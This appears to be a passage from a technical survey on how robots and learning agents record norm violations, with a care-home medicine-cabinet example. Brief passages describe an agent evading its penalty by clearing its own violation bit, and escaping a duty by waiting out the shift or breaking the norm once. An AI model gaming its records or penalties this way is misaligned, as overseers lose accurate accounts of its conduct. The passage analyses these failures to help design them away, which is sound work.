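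Anscombe (1958) argues in *On Brute Facts* that exceptions cannot all be listed beforehand, which would mean a designer cannot give each one a field. A customer who orders potatoes, receives them and gets a bill owes the grocer money, unless the transaction was a scene in an amateur film, and one can always imagine a further circumstance that would change the answer again. Anscombe advises leaving exceptional circumstances aside until there is a reason to consider them. A designer who follows this advice would store enough to identify the opening when an excuse turns up, without trying to guess the excuse. She also points out that some misfortunes do not count as exceptions. A customer who loses everything and goes to prison cannot pay but still owes the money, and a robot that finds the nurses' station locked likewise still owes its report.

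For Anscombe, a fact is brute only relative to some other description. The fact that the grocer supplied potatoes is brute relative to the debt, but not relative to the fact that he carried them to the house and left them there. Similarly, "opened alone" is evidence for a violation, but it is also a conclusion drawn from a door sensor and a camera. If a nurse was standing just outside the camera's view, only the raw readings would help to correct it. How much raw detail to keep depends on a judgement about which corrections are likely. Storing "no person detected by the door camera" seems a reasonable stopping point, since it takes hardly more space than "alone" and doesn't assume that nobody else was there.

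A stored verdict preserves the judgement made at the time, provided it also identifies the rule. If the care home rewrites norm 1 at step 100, a program that derives every verdict afresh will judge the opening at step 40 by a rule that did not yet exist. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) identifies the rule by attaching its identifier to every normative conclusion it produces. Stored verdicts also address another risk, which is that a robot allowed to reconsider its own conduct might become good at finding excuses. The verdict and the facts behind it fit in a few bytes, so it would be poor design to keep only one of them.

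### Log, fact set or automaton state

A full log contains every state and action of the shift. We can use it to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the shift began, including whether the robot complied with a norm written afterwards. In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) evaluate norms on such recordings. They first map the raw data to institutional terms, such as "buyer" and "pays", so that the same norm can apply to different robots and shops. They then classify each norm as fulfilled, violated or neutral. At step 60, robot B has neither reported nor handed anything out, so norm 2 is neutral for it, which a yes-or-no verdict could not show.

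A log's drawback is its size, since the robot has to search it. Keeping only the last $k$ steps does not solve this. If the breach happens at step 40 and the robot reaches the bedside at step 90, the window has to cover 50 steps, and a slower robot would need more. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling contrast such windows with a fixed-size memory, which can hold a few events from arbitrarily far back.

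A set of facts is a memory of that second sort. It contains the openings, reports and authorisations and leaves out the 190 or so steps on which nothing relevant happened. People can read it, and the same facts can serve several norms. But the designer has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and this one contains nothing that could be used to check a norm about corridor speed.

An automaton's state is smaller still. For norm 2 it is the single bit *unreported*, which the robot updates without searching anything. But the bit can be interpreted only with the automaton. If the care home decides at step 100 that each opening needs its own report, the robot can still get the number of openings from a log or a fact set, but not from the bit, which has the same value after one unreported opening as after two.

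Revisable verdicts also increase the memory that norm 2 needs. The earlier count of two groups of histories assumed that only a report could end the duty. Suppose messages can also excuse individual openings. One robot has unreported openings at steps 40 and 55, and another has one at step 40 only. A message excusing the opening at step 40 frees the second robot to hand out medicine but not the first, so their histories belong in different groups. For any two different sets of openings, some series of messages clears one set and not the other, so $m$ possible openings give $2^m$ groups.

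A designer can compute a fact set from a log and an automaton state from a fact set, but cannot reverse either step. It therefore makes sense to keep a richer form somewhere and give the policy only the bit.

### In the world, in the agent or outside it

The care home could seal the cabinet door with paper that tears when the door opens. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) formalize such traces in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees the agent made a different observation earlier. In their example, a reader who finds a folded page corner can be certain of having seen that page unfolded before. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be removed from the history without losing information about the next observation. In their experiments, agents learned to find a goal on a 13-by-13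 grid. A simple learner with 16 weights per action collected more reward with the shortest path visible on the ground than one with 64 weights did without the path.

A torn seal would be an artifact of an opening, but it is an inadequate record for norm 2. It proves that someone opened the cabinet, but anyone with a spare seal can replace it, so an intact seal does not prove that the cabinet stayed shut. Robot A's authorised-looking opening also tears the seal just as robot B's does. Neither robot can see the cabinet from the bedside. The theorem does not help either, because it concerns predicting the next observation, and the breach does not affect that prediction.

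Robot B still owes its report after the cabinet is resealed, whether or not any trace of the breach survives. A similar distinction appears in *The Construction of Social Reality*, an exchange about Searle's theory, where one objection is that a blip on a computer disk represents money but is not itself money, and that Searle confuses a record with the thing recorded.

A record in the robot's own world model is available at the bedside, where the robot needs it. The danger to the record comes from the robot's own software, especially the code that rebuilds the model from each new observation. Peshkin and colleagues go further and let the agent write its own memory. In their test problem, a cart shuttles between a loading and an unloading point and cannot see whether it is loaded. It has one extra bit, with one action to set it and one to clear it, and must learn when to use them. The cart's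 reward depends on real deliveries, so a false bit only lowers its reward. Under norm 2, however, if the trainers compute the penalty from the bit, clearing the bit avoids the penalty as well as reporting does, and much faster. An automatic update rule, outside the robot's choice of actions, removes this incentive. It also avoids spending a step on writing the record, during which the robot would have opened the cabinet but have no record of it.

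The third place to keep the record is a monitor outside the robot. Dastani and colleagues assume that a monitor may know nothing about how an agent works internally but can observe everything it does. Their monitor can also make a forbidden action impossible, as a ticket gate does. A monitor in the care home could lock robot B's tray until it reports. That would enforce norm 2, but a robot without the bit would stay at the bedside trying to use the locked tray, with no nurse there to receive a report. The monitor therefore has to send its result back to the robot, as happens in the learning systems that Alcaraz builds on.

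| Place | Who can alter the record | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Seal on the cabinet | Anyone with access to the door and a spare seal | Anyone standing in front of the cabinet |
| Robot's world model | The robot's software and its maintainers | The robot at any time; staff only with a diagnostic tool |
| Outside monitor | Its administrators, and the robot if they give it write access | Staff and auditors; the robot over a working link |

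### A record for norms 1 and 2

For the care home, a monitor that keeps a set of facts and sends the robot one read-only bit combines most of these advantages. The monitor writes an entry for every opening, including robot A's. Robot B's entry looks like this after step 60.

| Field | Value | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 1 | Other entries can refer to this opening |
| Agent | Robot B | The monitor watches several robots |
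| Act and object | Opened cabinet 2 | An authorisation may cover only one cabinet |
| Time | Step 40 | Separates repeated openings and matches them to authorisations |
| People present | None detected by the door camera | Staff can correct it if the camera missed someone |
| Authorisation | Night nurse, one opening, steps 30–50; received at step 60 | Changes the verdict without changing the event |
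| Verdicts | Step 40: norm 1 violated. Step 60: not violated | Shows what the robot had to go on at each time |
| Rule | Norm 1, first version | A later change of wording does not apply backwards |
| Report | None | Norm 2 depends on it |

The monitor sets *unreported* to true if the latest verdict on any opening is "violated" and that opening has not been reported. Robot B keeps the last value it received, in case the link fails on the way to the patient. *Unreported* is true from step 40 to step 60 and false afterwards, and the robot may hand out the medicine at step 90.

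A breach of norm 2 gets its own entry, with the handout recorded as the act. The entry also needs the recipient, because someone may have to check on the patient, and the number of the opening that gave rise to the duty. Suppose the night nurse's message arrives only at step 100, after robot B has handed out the medicine with *unreported* still true. The monitor can use the entry number to find the handout and revise that verdict along with the first. It should add the new verdict and keep the old one, because the care home will want to know why robot B handed out medicine while its own state contained an unreported breach, even though with hindsight it broke neither norm.

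## Writing the rule that carries a record forward

Between step 41 and step 59, robot B did nothing mentioned in norm 2, yet *unreported* had to stay true. Software that computes each state from the one before needs a rule for those steps as much as for the opening. Designers easily overlook this because people assume that a fact stays true until something changes it. AI researchers found in the 1960s, when they tried to describe the effects of actions in logic, that this assumption isn't built into logic.

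### Why persistence has to be stated

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the situation calculus, a logical language in which each action leads from one situation to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates a problem with this approach using two rules. Painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, the rules imply that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

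A designer can rule this out with *frame axioms*, which state what each action leaves unchanged. With $M$ actions and $N$ properties, this takes almost $MN$ axioms, so a care-home robot with 20 actions and 50 properties would need nearly 1,000. The *frame problem* is how to specify what stays unchanged without writing all these axioms.

The designer wants a default, which *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* (1985) words as "Generally, things remain as they were". Classical logic can't express such a default because adding a premise never removes a conclusion, whereas the conclusion that an object keeps its color has to be withdrawn if someone moves the object into a pot of paint. Researchers spent much of the 1980s developing logics that allow exceptions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the technical problem as more or less solved. Most symbolic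 AI programs use the simple "sleeping dog" strategy of changing only the facts that an action affects.

A robot that rebuilds its world model from each observation avoids the frame problem, because it looks again instead of inferring what has stayed the same. In effect, it discards facts by default instead of keeping them. Robot B's breach was lost this way because the latest observation didn't show it.

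The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that how well the default works depends on the choice of properties. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so turning the fridge on or off changes an enormous number of facts. A designer can make a milder version of this mistake by storing "steps since the unattended opening", which changes at every step. Storing "opened alone at step 40" gives a robot with a clock the same information without needing to be updated.

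### The update rule and its tie

Let $r_t$ be the value of a record after step $t$, and let $\mathit{set}_t$ and $\mathit{clear}_t$ be true if step $t$ contains an event that sets or clears it. The update rule is

$$r_t = \mathit{set}_t \lor (r_{t-1} \land \neg\,\mathit{clear}_t), \qquad r_0 = \text{false}.$$

The record holds after a step if that step set it, or if it already held and that step did not clear it. An unattended opening sets the record *unreported*, and a report clears it. The part in brackets makes the record persist by default. Without it, the rule reduces to $r_t = \mathit{set}_t$, and the record of robot B's breach disappears one step after the breach happens. A latch is the special case in which $\mathit{clear}_t$ is never true.

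If one step both sets and clears the record, this rule makes it true. The alternative,

$$r_t = (\mathit{set}_t \lor r_{t-1}) \land \neg\,\mathit{clear}_t,$$

makes it false. Suppose robot B can report by radio, and in a single step it reports the opening from step 40 while its arm opens the cabinet again. Under the first rule it still owes a report, and under the second the new breach leaves no trace. Norm 2 settles this case, because it requires a report after the opening. The price is that a robot which reports an opening at the very moment of making it has to report again.

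For a record that grants permission, the reverse is safer. If a nurse authorises an opening and a doctor withdraws the authorisation within the same step, *authorised* should end up false, because a wrong "false" leads to a delay rather than a breach. Shorter steps make such ties rarer, but the designer still has to pick a rule for the rest.

### Three older notations for the same rule

STRIPS, a planning system from around 1970, describes a state as a set of facts and gives each action an *add list* and a *delete list*. The next state is

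$$S' = (S \setminus \mathit{Del}) \cup \mathit{Add},$$

so any fact on neither list carries over. Deletion comes first, which means that a fact on both lists ends up true. Basic STRIPS actions always have the same effects, so "open the cabinet" has to become two actions. One is available only when no nurse is present and has *unreported* on its add list, and the other is available only when a nurse is there and leaves *unreported* alone.

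The situation calculus reaches the same result by logic. Brachman and Levesque (2005) collect everything that can make a fact $F$ true into one condition, $P_F$, and everything that can make it false into another, $N_F$. They then assume that these lists are complete: if $F$ went from false to true, $P_F$ must have held, and if it went from true to false, $N_F$ must have held. Together these statements yield a *successor-state axiom*, the form that Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, introduced:

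$$F(\mathit{do}(a,s)) \equiv P_F(a,s) \lor \bigl(F(s) \land \neg N_F(a,s)\bigr).$$

Here $\mathit{do}(a,s)$ is the situation that results from doing $a$ in $s$. For *unreported*, $P_F$ is "$a$ is opening the cabinet and no nurse is present in $s$", and $N_F$ is "$a$ is reporting and a nurse is present in $s$". The robot with 50 properties now needs 50 axioms instead of nearly 1,000. If $P_F$ and $N_F$ could both hold, the effect rules would contradict each other, so the designer has to handle such cases before combining the rules.

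The assumption of completeness is strong. If a designer lists reporting as the only clearing event, nothing else ends the duty, so the night nurse's message at step 60 would have no effect on robot B.

The *event calculus* starts from a dated list of events instead of a chain of situations. A fact $f$ holds at time $t$ if some event at an earlier time $t_1$ initiated it and no event at a time $t_2$ in between terminated it:

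$$\mathit{HoldsAt}(f,t) \leftarrow \exists t_1 < t:\ \mathit{Initiated}(f,t_1) \land \neg\exists t_2:\ t_1 < t_2 < t \land \mathit{Terminated}(f,t_2).$$

An event that terminates the fact at the moment of its initiation now takes effect with $t_1 \le t_2$ but not with $t_1 < t_2$. This notation suits a monitor that keeps a set of dated facts, because the order in which the facts arrive does not matter. If news of a report made at step 50 reaches the monitor only at step 85, the next query gives correct answers for every time after step 50. A monitor that had kept only the bit would have to rerun the update rule from step 50. The drawback is that the event calculus has to search the stored facts at each query.

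A designer can also do without the record. *Non-Markovian Control in the Situation Calculus* (Gabaldon, 2002) lets the conditions and effects of an action refer directly to past situations. The designer could then use Norm 2 as written, as a condition on handing out medicine, but the robot would need access to its history whenever it checked the condition.

### Yesterday, since and once

In all of these notations except Gabaldon's, the designer first has to think of the bit. With temporal logic, the designer can write the norm as a statement about the past and derive the bits from it. *Rewarding Behaviors* automates this for history-dependent rewards. It uses statements about the past on the grounds that whether an agent deserves a reward in a given state should depend on what has happened, not on what happens later.

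*Pure-Past Action Masking*, by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, uses pure-past linear temporal logic, which adds the operators "yesterday" and "since" to the usual "not" and "and". "Once $\varphi$" is short for "true since $\varphi$".

| Formula | Reading | True at step $t$ if | How to compute it at step $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ominus\varphi$ | Yesterday $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ was true at step $t-1$ | Look up the stored value of $\varphi$ |
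| $\varphi \,\mathcal{S}\, \psi$ | $\varphi$ since $\psi$ | $\psi$ was true at some step up to $t$, and $\varphi$ at every step after it | $\psi$ is true now, or $\varphi$ is true now and the stored value of $\varphi \,\mathcal{S}\, \psi$ is true |
| $\text{once } \varphi$ | At some time $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ was true at some step up to $t$ | $\varphi$ is true now, or the stored value of $\text{once } \varphi$ is true |

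Three labels are enough for the care home. Let $o$ be true at a step in which the robot opens the cabinet with no nurse present, $r$ at a step in which it reports to a nurse, and $m$ at a step in which it hands out medicine. Then *unreported* is $\neg r \,\mathcal{S}\, o$, "no report since an unattended opening", and the last column of the table expands it to

$$\neg r \,\mathcal{S}\, o \;\equiv\; o \lor \bigl(\neg r \land \ominus(\neg r \,\mathcal{S}\, o)\bigr).$$

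This is the update rule again, with setting taking priority when an opening and a report occur at the same step. To give clearing priority, the designer has to write $\neg r \,\mathcal{S}\, (o \land \neg r)$. Adding "and no report now" to the outside of the original formula is not equivalent, because the opening counts again one step later. The formula "once $o$" gives a latch, so robot B would owe a report for the rest of the shift however often it reported.

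The robot violates norm 1 whenever $o$ is true, and norm 2 whenever

$$m \land \ominus(\neg r \,\mathcal{S}\, o)$$

is true. "Yesterday" is there because the duty must already exist when the robot hands out the medicine.

To evaluate a formula, the robot needs only the present labels and the truth values that the formula's parts had one step earlier. Varricchione and colleagues prove this by working up from the smallest parts. A bare label has its present value. "Not" and "and" depend only on the present values of their parts. "Yesterday $\varphi$" is the stored value of $\varphi$, and the expansion above defines "since" using only the present and previous steps. So if two histories have the same present labels and stored values, the formula has the same truth value in both, whatever their lengths. The work per step is proportional to the length of the formula and does not depend on the length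 of the episode.

The stored values must include the value of the formula itself. Without it, the rule could not distinguish a shift that begins with an unattended opening and two quiet steps from one that begins with three quiet steps. The labels $o$ and $r$ are false at steps 2 and 3 in both shifts, yet only the first robot owes a report. *Preemptive Restraining Bolts*, an earlier paper by Varricchione and colleagues, states the result for "proper" subformulas, which leaves the formula out, although the proof uses it. Their *Pure-Past Action Masking* corrects the wording.

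In practice the robot can skip most of the parts and store only the values that "yesterday" and "since" look up. For norm 2 that is the single bit $\neg r \,\mathcal{S}\, o$, as few as the earlier count of groups allows. In the water-tank example, the controller may open a closed valve only if

$$\ominus \mathit{closed} \land \ominus\ominus \mathit{closed},$$

which takes two bits, one for each step back. Written in future-looking logic, the same limit restricts the steps after the valve moves, so a controller has to work out which present actions will leave it able to comply. The past version is already a test on the present action, and Varricchione and colleagues use it as one, allowing an action only while its formula is true. The logic does have a limit. Since each formula needs a fixed number of bits, none can keep an unbounded count of openings that each need their own report.

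### The care-home norms as an automaton

The recursion can also be used to translate the formulas mechanically into an automaton. Each combination of stored truth values becomes an internal state, so $k$ stored bits give at most $2^k$ states. The automaton starts in the state where every stored value is false. For each state and each combination of labels, the recursion gives the next state, and the violation formulas give the verdicts on the step. The designer can then delete unreachable states and merge states that give the same verdicts on every continuation.

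For norms 1 and 2 this produces two states, "nothing owed" and "report owed". Norm 1 adds no states because its formula contains no "yesterday" or "since". An unattended opening leads to "report owed" from either state. A step with a report and no unattended opening leads to "nothing owed", and every other step leaves the state unchanged. The table shows the automaton's run over a compressed shift of six steps.

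| Step | What the robot does | True labels | State before | Norm 1 | Norm 2 | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the cabinet beside a nurse | None | Nothing owed | Kept | Kept | Nothing owed |
| 2 | Opens the cabinet alone | $o$ | Nothing owed | Violated | Kept | Report owed |
| 3 | Walks down the corridor | None | Report owed | Kept | Kept | Report owed |
| 4 | Hands out medicine | $m$ | Report owed | Kept | Violated | Report owed |
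| 5 | Reports to a nurse | $r$ | Report owed | Kept | Kept | Nothing owed |
| 6 | Hands out medicine | $m$ | Nothing owed | Kept | Kept | Nothing owed |

Steps 4 and 6 have the same label but different verdicts because the automaton is in a different state at each. A robot without the persistence rule would lose the record at step 3. After step 4 the robot still has to make its report, because breaking norm 2 does not discharge the duty created by breaking norm 1.

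### World models whose memory nobody has written

Many recent world models are neural networks that learn from examples to predict the next video frame or text description. They have no add lists or successor-state axioms, so a fact persists in them only to the extent that training has made the network retain it.

Small errors add up when such a model runs on its own predictions, which is called a *rollout*. The survey *World Models* (2026) cites a bound under which the gap between predicted and real reward grows in proportion to both the length of the rollout and the error per step. Suppose a network stores the record of a breach as a single bit and preserves it with probability 0.99 at each step, independently. The record of the breach at step 40 then survives to the bedside at step 90 with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. The written rule always preserves the record, provided the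 labels are right.

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, tested persistence by turning the camera away from a scene and then back. In one scene, the camera turns away as a cat is about to jump onto a bed, and the cat should be on the bed when the camera returns. Across 9,600 videos from 23 models, objects tended to reappear in the state they were in when the camera turned away, which follows the law of inertia but leaves out the events that should override it.

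Lu and colleagues found that events that moved an object to a new place raised the score for its state on return by 0.038 on average, while events that changed it in place, such as folding or tipping, lowered the score by 0.068. They suggest that a new position gives the model something to track. Changes in place were the hardest case and are the closest to a norm violation, since a breach of norm 1 gives the model nothing to track.

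They also report that a larger model did no better. In one model family, the score fell from 0.66 at 1.3 billion parameters to 0.62 at 14 billion. This is weak evidence about scale, because the object reappeared in a form that could be judged in only 14% and 18% of the two models' videos.

Keeping a scene unchanged and keeping track of events appear to be separate abilities, but a low score for tracking events can also mean that the events never started. *WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao et al., 2026) compared nine video models on 260 cases. HY-WorldPlay came first on all seven measures of static memory but scored only 0.294 out of 1 for dynamic memory, against 0.808 for the best model. A case scores zero if its event never starts, and HY-WorldPlay started only 31.7% of events. Dividing 0.294 by 0.317 gives an average score of about 0.93 for the events that did start, so the model's low score came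 mainly from failing to start events rather than from losing track of them.

The same benchmark offers better evidence of forgetting. When the camera looked away and returned three times, the average score for the appearance of objects fell by 0.229 between the first and third return. Part of the drop came from badly aimed returns. For environments, Zhou and colleagues could compare only well-aimed returns, and scores still fell by 0.135 to 0.152. Passing one memory test is therefore weak evidence that a system will still remember five or fifty steps later.

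Text-based models do better in rule-governed environments. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict how a simulated environment responds to an agent's actions. They had agents choose actions inside the model, replayed those actions in the environment itself, and divided the success rate by the rate agents achieved when they acted in the environment directly. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the ratio was 91% to 96% in three rule-governed environments, but 67% in an online shop with open-ended search results. Starting the model's predictions from real search results raised one agent's ratio in the shop from 56% to nearly 100%.

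That remedy would not help robot B, because no new observation can reveal its breach. Li and colleagues also gave their model a full log of the dialogue so far as input, rather than a state that each step overwrites.

### Adding memory to a learned model

Researchers disagree about what causes the failure. *MemoBench* (2026), in which no model scored above 0.6 for making objects reappear, concludes that designers have to build memory in explicitly. *Persistent Computational State* (2026) argues instead that, for the class of models it examines, the surrounding software loses the state. Saving the last frame and the state of the random-number generator, then restoring both after an interruption, reproduced the uninterrupted video byte for byte. Both conclusions can be right, because restoring a saved state perfectly does not add information that the state never contained.

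Explicit memory improves consistency. Zhou, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Learning 3D Persistent Embodied World Models*, gave a video model a 3D map that it updates after each stretch of generated video and consults before the next. The model scored 22.5 decibels on a standard measure of how closely frames match the true scene, compared with 17.5 for a model without the map and 19.0 for one that stored past snapshots instead. *Beyond Pixel Histories* (2026) goes further with a 3D state that keeps evolving outside the camera's view, but training it requires the correct 3D structure of each scene, so someone still has to specify what the state contains.

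More memory is not always better. In *WorldMemBench*, Zhou and colleagues tested one model with three kinds of memory: a window of recent frames, the full history, and recent frames plus older ones relevant to the current view. The window did worst on most measures. Adding relevant older frames beat the window on all eleven measures and the full history on eight. *Memory Tax* (2026) likewise finds that extra memory operations can cause losses that offset their benefits.

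According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), most of these memories store what was visible, and only a few systems model what changed off-screen. This is the more basic problem for norms, because a record of visible surfaces cannot represent "opened alone and not yet reported". When the norm is known in advance, a designer can let the learned model predict trays and doors and add the written bit alongside it.

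### Learning the constraint from labelled histories

Sometimes nobody can write the norm down, but people can look at a recording and tell whether the agent behaved acceptably. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, train a recurrent neural network on such recordings. At each step the network combines the state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and a vector of numbers $h_t$ into a new vector,

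$$h_{t+1} = f(s_t, h_t, a_t),$$

and outputs the probability that the step is safe. The product of these probabilities is the predicted probability that the whole history is safe, so one bad step is enough to condemn it. The vector $h$ plays the part of the record and $f$ that of the update rule, except that training determines both. The policy receives $h$ along with the state.

The network classified 97% to 99% of histories correctly after training on about 400,000 of them per task, which a robot working one shift a day would need about 1,100 years to produce. Accuracy is also a weak measure when breaches are rare. If one shift in a hundred violates norm 2, a network that labels every shift safe is right 99% of the time. The constraints in the main experiments apply to averages over the last 20 or 50 steps, such as a limit on a walking robot's mean speed, so older events stop counting.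 These tasks do not test whether the network can count an unreported breach in full until the robot reports it.

Low and Kumar also trained policies that could not see $h$. These policies did worse on three tasks but performed decently on almost all tasks, apparently because the present state often indicates what happened earlier. For example, a robot that has been running fast is usually still running fast. But when robots A and B are at the bedside, their present states don't indicate what they did earlier.

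A label on a whole history does not show which step was at fault. *TraCeS* (2025) learns to estimate how much each step contributed to a violation, using only an "accept" or "reject" label for each history. It also finds that a baseline whose cost model does not represent history can be less stable. Neither method produces a rule that a nurse or an auditor could read.

*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) instead presents a method that learns an automaton from example runs by merging states that appear equivalent. The method enforces given safety properties throughout learning, so every run the finished automaton allows satisfies them. People can therefore specify the rules they already know and leave the rest to be learned. For example, the care home could impose norm 2 as a fixed property and let the robot learn the order of patient visits from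 past shifts.

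## Deciding when a record is cleared

The update rule keeps a record until some event clears it, and the designer has to choose which events do. The simplest choice is none, which makes the record a latch that never loses a violation. But if the agent's penalties depend on the latch, a second violation may add no further penalty.

### When the second violation is free

In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) encountered this problem in a computer game. A merchant crosses a map from home to a market, collecting wood from trees and ore from rocks. It earns points for collecting each item and for unloading it at the market, and loses points for unloading anywhere else. Bandits attack in dangerous areas. The merchant can fight them, hand over its goods or try to escape, though escape always fails in these experiments.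 Without norms, it learns to take the route with the most resources and to fight.

Two "pacifist" norms change this. The first requires the merchant to stay out of dangerous areas, with a penalty of 5 for violations. The second requires it to give up its goods if bandits attack it in one, with a penalty of 120. A restraining bolt trains the merchant to obey. It runs an automaton for each norm and subtracts the penalty whenever a step takes the automaton into a "violated" state. The map forces the merchant through one dangerous area, then lets it choose between a safe path and a route with more resources that passes through a second dangerous area.

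The first norm's automaton checks whether "at some time, the merchant is in danger" is true. Once that statement is true it stays true, so the automaton never leaves its violated state and the merchant loses 5 points at every later step. Suppose the merchant has ten steps left at the fork and both paths are equally long. It then loses 50 points whichever path it takes, so it does better by collecting the extra resources. Raising the penalty from 5 to 5,000 would not help, because the merchant would still lose the same amount on both paths. Applying the penalty only once, when the statement first becomes true, would not help either, because entering the second area would still add no penalty.

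Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. The trained merchant gives up its goods in the first dangerous area and avoids the second, which they say it would not have done without the reset. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) later computed the smallest penalties that enforce the same two norms as 2.9 for danger and 67.7 for keeping the goods. A very small penalty is enough to keep the merchant out of the second area if it applies to each new violation.

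### Back to the start or back one step

The reset depends on the kind of norm. Let $q_t$ be the automaton's state before step $t$, $q_0$ its initial state, and $\delta(q_t, \ell_t)$ the state it would normally reach on reading the labels $\ell_t$. The next state is

$$q_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \delta(q_t,\ell_t) & \text{if this is not a violated state,} \\ q_0 & \text{if it is, and the duty is momentary or has a deadline,} \\ q_t & \text{if it is, and the duty must be maintained.} \end{cases}$$

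According to Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, the reset serves to stop the penalties once the agent has put the violation right and to let the automaton detect the next one.

Maintained duties need their own rule because they are still in force after a violation. For example, the robot that has visited an infectious patient must stay out of the kitchen until someone disinfects it. If entering the kitchen sent the automaton back to its start state, the duty would vanish and the robot could stay there. Returning the automaton to the previous state keeps the duty in force, so every further step in the kitchen is a new violation.

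This rule fails when the event that triggers the duty is also the first violation of it. If the infectious patient is in the kitchen, the robot's visit both starts the duty and breaks it. The state one step back is then the initial state, so the robot is free to move around among the food. The designer can fix this by sending the automaton to "duty in force" instead.

With the resets in place, each arrival at a violated state is one violation. Neufeld and colleagues use this to prove that, when the norms do not conflict, a policy that is optimal for every norm also minimises the discounted number of violations of each. At a discount factor of 0.9, a violation ten steps later adds only about a third as much to this number. The number also depends on how the norm is worded. The merchant's norm forbids being in danger, so three steps in a dangerous area are three violations, whereas a norm against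 entering the area would be violated only once.

For norm 2 in the care home, the choice of reset rule decides whether the robot still has to report. As before, let $o$ be an unattended opening, $r$ a report and $m$ a handout of medicine. A designer can treat norm 2 as a deadline duty (report before the first handout) or as a maintained duty (hand out nothing until you have reported). Both translate into the same violation formula,

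$$\Diamond\bigl(o \land (\neg r \;\mathcal{U}\; m)\bigr),$$

which reads "at some time the robot opens the cabinet alone, and then makes no report until it hands out medicine". The automaton is therefore the same too. But under the deadline rule, a forbidden handout sends it back to "nothing owed", so the robot escapes its report by breaking norm 2 once. Under the maintenance rule it stays at "report owed", which is what the care home wants. The formula defines a violation but leaves open what the agent owes afterwards, so the designer has to specify that separately.

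### A record that ends too early

In another version of the game, Neufeld and colleagues forbid the merchant to cut wood, with a penalty of 100 points, but permit it while the merchant has no wood. A second formula implements the permission by returning the 100 points whenever the merchant cuts a tree with no wood in its inventory. After training, the merchant cuts exactly one tree.

This permission also needs the reset. Without the reset, both formulas would stay true after the first, permitted tree, and the penalty and the repayment would cancel at every later step. A second tree would change nothing, so one permitted act would disable the prohibition for the rest of the game.

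Even with the reset, the only record of the first tree is the inventory, which shows only what the merchant has now. Once the merchant hands its wood to bandits, it looks as if it had never cut any, and it is permitted to cut another tree. A merchant under both this permission and the pacifist norms could cut a tree before every attack.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the norm is for. If the norm limits how much wood the merchant may carry, the inventory is the right record. If it protects the trees, the merchant needs a latch, a separate bit for "has cut wood on this trip" that stays true until the trip ends. The latch causes no trouble here because a permission that the merchant can use only once should stay used.

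### Grounds for clearing

To keep a record from lasting forever or ending by accident, a designer has to specify which events clear it. Five grounds for clearing a record cover most cases.

| Ground | Care-home example | What the designer has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The robot returns a tray it took while alone | The repair fits the violation |
| Report | The robot tells a nurse about the opening | A nurse received the report |
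| Pardon | The head nurse excuses the robot from reporting | The head nurse has the authority and means this opening |
| Expiry | A patient's request for a glass of water lapses after an hour | The robot cannot escape a duty by waiting |
| End of episode | The shift ends at step 200 | Nobody still needs what the robot owes |

Stopping a violation is not on the list. Robot B stopped breaking norm 1 when it shut the cabinet, but it still owed the report. In international law, a United Nations text on the responsibility of states similarly treats ending a breach as separate from making reparation for it. Ending the breach also protects the rule's continuing validity. By contrast, a latch leaves the merchant with no reason to follow the rule again after one breach.

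A pardon differs from the night nurse's authorisation, which meant that robot B had not violated norm 1. If the head nurse pardons robot B, the violation stands and only the duty to report it ends. If a monitor records both in the same way, an auditor who relies on it will be wrong in one of the two cases about whether robot B violated the norm.

Expiry suits duties that stop being useful over time. In the simulation by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, the cleaner's duty ends when the river is clean or the time limit is up. A report about an unattended opening stays useful for longer. If the duty to report expired after 30 steps, robot B could open the cabinet at step 40, walk slowly, and hand out the medicine at step 90 without telling anyone.

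Designers often make records expire at the end of an episode without noticing, because the update rule starts every episode with $r_0 = \text{false}$. This is harmless in training, where each simulated shift begins in a fresh care home. In a real care home, the cabinet may still be missing a tray the next morning, so the robot should load its starting value from the monitor. Otherwise, the easiest way for the robot to deal with a violation late in the shift is to wait for the shift to end.

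### Duties that survive their own violation

Missing a deadline ends some duties and leaves others in force. Someone who fails to pay an invoice within 30 days still has to pay it, perhaps with a late fee. Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn (2014) call this kind of duty perdurant in *Modeling Obligations with Event-Calculus*. They model it as in force from time $n$ to time $m$, with a deadline $d$ in between. Missing $d$ is a violation, but the duty continues until $m$.

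Other duties lapse at once. An Australian telecommunications code requires suppliers to acknowledge a complaint immediately if the customer makes it in person or by telephone. Hashmi and colleagues model this as a duty in force at a single instant, so in their model a supplier who says nothing has violated the duty and is no longer bound by it. Requiring a late acknowledgement would take a further duty.

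The contrary-to-duty obligation that Neufeld and colleagues tested in the arcade game Pac-Man lapses just as fast. If the agent ate a ghost that a norm forbade it to eat, it had to give up a turn. A conflicting norm with higher priority required it to eat a ghost early in the game. The best version of the agent broke the first norm about 1.1 times per game but failed to give up the turn only 0.003 times per game.

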